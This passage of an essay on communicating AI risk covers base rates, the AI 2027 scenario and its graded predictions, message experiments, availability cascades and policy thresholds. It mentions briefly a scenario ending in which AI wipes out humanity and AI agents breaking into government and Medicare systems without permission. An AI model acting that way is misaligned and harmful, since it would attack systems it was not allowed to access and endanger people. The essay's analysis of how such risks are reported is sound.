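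| Move a company's records to a new system (160 hours) | No | No | No | No |

Most people could read this table in seconds, but it doesn't show how often models fail. If success falls with task length at the rate in the earlier worked example (β = 0.5), the leading model's chance of merging the customer lists rose from about 35% in March 2025 to 52% in August. The table shows this as a change from "no" to "yes". If "yes" required an 80% success rate, the table would have three yeses instead of ten.

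The choice of tasks can also mislead readers. Listing only tasks of 13 to 39 hours could make it look as if AI went from useless to fully capable within a few months of 2026. An honest writer would settle the list before anyone tests the models, keep some tasks that the models still fail, and report the success rates.

Rachit Dubey, who co-wrote the lake study, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", because both charts represent the same warming. They do, but the researchers think the lake chart creates an illusion of a sudden shift. A caption saying that the winters warmed gradually might correct that impression.

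Nobody seems to have tested whether the lake result carries over to AI. It might not, because the lake chart shows a town losing something, while a new "yes" in the AI table could look like an advertisement.

### Pairing a story with its base rate

A base rate is how often something happens among all the cases in which it could. Here is how a reporter might write about KitKat, the San Francisco cat, without one:

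> A driverless taxi has killed a much-loved cat outside a corner shop. Neighbours are asking who will be next.

And with one:

> A driverless taxi has killed a much-loved cat outside a corner shop. The cars have no sensors underneath, so they can lose track of an animal, or perhaps a small child, there. By the company's count, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. We don't know how often they hit animals compared with human drivers.

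The second version keeps the cat and adds the weakness that his death revealed, but drops the suggestion that people are in growing danger.

Most AI incidents have no known base rate, and honest reporting includes that fact. For example, "An AI agent broke into a government website, and no public figures show how often agents do this" is accurate. "AI agents are breaking into government websites" is misleading because the plural implies a trend when the evidence is a single case.

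Adding numbers may weaken the story, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the original Rokia experiment. Forgetting is probably a bigger problem, because a day later many readers will remember the cat but not the rate. Choosing a typical incident over the most shocking one helps, because what readers remember will still be roughly right. But typical incidents are dull and give readers little information about rare disasters.

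### Writing a scenario

A scenario turns trend lines into a sequence of events. The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who extrapolated trends, ran war games and consulted experts to write it. *AI 2027* describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up the creation of even more capable ones. In one of its two endings, people slow AI development, and in the other, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity.

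AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 scenario's website in the first few weeks, and talks at Harvard and OpenAI. *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. It has probably reached more people outside the field than METR's chart, but nobody has measured how much it changed readers' beliefs.

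Because the scenario makes specific predictions, people can check them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
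| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised this to between 70% and 90% in August. At 75%, something predicted to take a year takes 16 months. The scenario's forecasters graded their own predictions, but FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". Most other forecasts underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts, the public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics all expected slower progress over 18 months than occurred.

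Even forecasters who follow AI closely can misjudge how the public will react to it. Lifland and colleagues say the scenario was furthest off on how salient AI would be to the public. They also wonder whether they chose a poor measure, because the survey they used shows no increase, yet AI seems much more salient than it did a year ago.

### Why detail persuades

The main objection to scenarios is that adding detail makes a story feel more likely even though it makes the story less likely. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares this effect with a problem that Tversky and Kahneman devised. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy. Most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

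Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, supposes that the scenario requires eight unlikely events, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying these gives a probability of about four in 100 billion. This treats the events as independent, but a company whose AI can already do research is much more likely to achieve the next advance. If each event had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the scenario would have a 17% chance. The danger also doesn't depend on this scenario, since a catastrophe could come later or in some other way.

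Marcus makes a stronger case about how readers respond. Kokotajlo and colleagues called their scenario "one of many possible futures", but in November 2025 they had to add a note that 2027 was only their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A title with one year in it can't convey this difference. Suppose the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives is 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029, 10% for 2030, and 43% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year, and the median is 2030.

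Making the story messier doesn't solve the problem. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because wars, scandals or new laws will probably disrupt the next few years. But adding a particular war would make the story less likely to come true, even though it would look more like real history.

Pearl, who wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios, says that readers take such scenarios for predictions even when the writer tells them not to. He argues that writers of such fiction start from a disaster and work backwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote their first scenario one period at a time, without aiming for any particular ending. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, and labelled it a recommendation, not a prediction. The label is clear, but Pearl's experience suggests that some readers will ignore it.

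Readers can also draw a different lesson than the writers hoped. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Marcus thinks stories about a race with China encourage both countries to go faster. Vance may well have had this doubt about China before he read the scenario, but it doesn't seem to have convinced him that a pause was possible.

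### Bringing distant consequences close

Another approach is to make a distant danger feel personal. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this for climate change with 1,654 American parents. Some parents read a factual report on two possible versions of 2050, one where society had acted on the climate and one where it had done little. Others read the same content in AI-written letters, framed as if from either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child. The letters from the child included the child's name and other details.

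Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither detectably changed support for climate policy. On a 7-point scale, the letter from the child changed support by −0.05, with a plausible range of −0.25 to 0.14. The letters raised the share of parents who gave a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity by three or four percentage points, which could easily be chance. They also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.30 to 0.42 points on a 7-point scale.

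One weakness is that Powdthavee and colleagues excluded the 32% of otherwise eligible parents who had not read both versions of the future. They had planned this exclusion, but it left 659 people in the report group, compared with 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If parents who cared about the climate were more likely to finish the letters, the exclusion should have made the letters look more effective than they were, so it probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect on policy support.

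A more interactive version had better results. For Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, participants told an AI system about their lives, then spent several minutes writing a story in which a policy problem affected them, while the system suggested phrases. In one study, with 1,007 people, cuts to medical training meant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the other, with 894, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted daily life. Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

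| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Expert-written story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for action | Expert-written story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for action | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The issue felt closer in both studies, but support for action rose substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also asked different questions about support in the second study, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. In the science study, support rose among people who knew little about the issue and hardly changed among the rest. Risks from AI agents may be more like satellite security, since few people know much about them and the parties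 are less divided over AI than over the climate. However, nobody has tried the system on AI risk.

This method can make an event feel close regardless of how likely it is. One example set-up for the As-If Machine is a world in which gravity stops working, and writing about a morning without gravity might make that feel close too. So a communicator who uses personal stories also has to say how likely the event is.

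### When concern feeds on itself

Any vivid message can set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), called an availability cascade. People hear others express a worry, which makes the danger easier to bring to mind and so more believable. They then express the worry themselves, and the process repeats. Some join in because they take others' concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. Activists can start a cascade deliberately.

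People overcount evidence when they treat repeated claims as independent. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, then meets five worried friends. She assumes each friend is twice as likely to worry if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the friends judged independently, the odds rise to 32 to 1, or a 97% chance. But if all five are repeating the same post, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance is only 67%.

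Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, and within about two years Congress had passed an expensive clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak, but others would say the campaign exposed a real problem with toxic waste.

A fear spread by a cascade can still be justified, and the same process can spread false calm, as it did among the students who sat in a room filling with smoke. Reporters can help by saying when ten stories about AI all come from one source.

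### False alarms and lost trust

A warning can be reasonable and still look foolish later. Suppose an expert correctly warns of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening. On average nine won't happen, and there is a 35% chance that none will. Preventing a danger can also make the warning look foolish. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which threatened to disrupt computers at the start of 2000, and many people then decided that the danger had never been real.

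Trust can suffer quickly when a forecast changes, as it did with *AI 2027*. After its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own estimate later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus concluded that artificial general intelligence would not arrive during Donald Trump's term.

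In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers back from late 2029 to mid-2028. An honest forecaster should revise a forecast in both directions, but someone who saw only the "postponed" headline would think the warning had failed.

People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often give no examples. One writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed and received none that qualified, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. Advocates can protect themselves from this accusation by giving a probability and a date from the start and saying what would change their minds.

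### Concern without understanding

People can also become more worried without knowing what would reduce the danger. A voter who hears about the Medicare break-in may support a law that makes companies report break-ins by their own AI agents. That law would be useful, but it would do nothing about a criminal who runs a downloaded model. Legislators could first test the law against several incidents that haven't happened yet, so that it doesn't address only the last one.

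Most message experiments measure how worried people are afterwards. Communicators could test their messages more strictly by also measuring whether people know what the evidence shows and which policies would help. If worry rises but this knowledge doesn't improve, the message has alarmed people without informing them.

### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners could fairly object that calm presentation can mislead too. If a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe but describes it in the tone of a sales report, listeners will reasonably infer from her tone that it isn't serious. Some campaigners add that carefully hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. Even Marcus, who dislikes *AI 2027*, mostly approves of its attempt to get people to act.

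Leaving people complacent is no more accurate than leaving them in a panic, but that doesn't justify exaggeration. Nobody knows how worried people ought to be about AI, so campaigners can't show that their audience's concern is at the right level. They can check whether people understand the facts, such as how fast the time horizon is growing. An honest rule for tone is to sound as worried as one is. A scientist who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can say that it frightens her, as long as she doesn't call catastrophe certain.

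### Advice for the public and for policymakers

Most people will give a message about AI a minute or two and forget most of its numbers. For this audience, communicators can reasonably lead with an incident if it is a fair example of the trend and they say how common such incidents are, or that nobody knows. Repeating one number for months helps. Communicators should also mention something that would reduce the danger, because the letters from the future made a good outcome seem less likely.

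Unlike most of the public, policymakers have staff who can read a long report, and American state legislators responded roughly as well to expert information as to stories. Policymakers can also fill some gaps in the evidence. For example, a government could require AI companies to report how many tasks their agents attempt and how often the agents break into systems without permission. Those figures would provide the base rate that stories about AI incidents lack.

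Policymakers can also agree in advance what they will do if a measurement passes a certain level. This matters more for AI than for slower trends. Suppose a government waits until AI reaches a worrying level, then takes 18 months to pass a law. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be 32 times as long by then. If the law already exists and takes effect two months after the threshold is crossed, the horizon will grow by only about half.

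A threshold could require a developer to keep an agent off the open internet if independent testers find that it can break into a standard practice network in at least half of its attempts. The restriction would last until the testers had checked the agent's safeguards. AI companies already do something similar. AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised their risk ratings for models that could help someone make biological weapons. But companies can move thresholds they set themselves, which is a good reason for governments to set some.

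The main risk is choosing the wrong number. One 2023 proposal recommended strict controls on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, including a commitment to withdraw any that weren't "absolutely trustworthy". At least one company had already released a model above that level without any catastrophe. A threshold that is too low invites accusations of raising a false alarm, while one based on a single test may fail when models become too capable for the test to measure, as happened with METR's older tasks. Governments therefore need several measures and a way to revise them, preferably one that doesn't let companies delay a threshold they are about to cross.

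Thresholds also reduce the need for public alarm at the critical moment. The owners of the leaking dam could agree with the village to lower the reservoir the same week that seepage passes a certain rate. The villagers would have to care about the dam once, when they make the agreement, and wouldn't need to follow the seepage figures every year.
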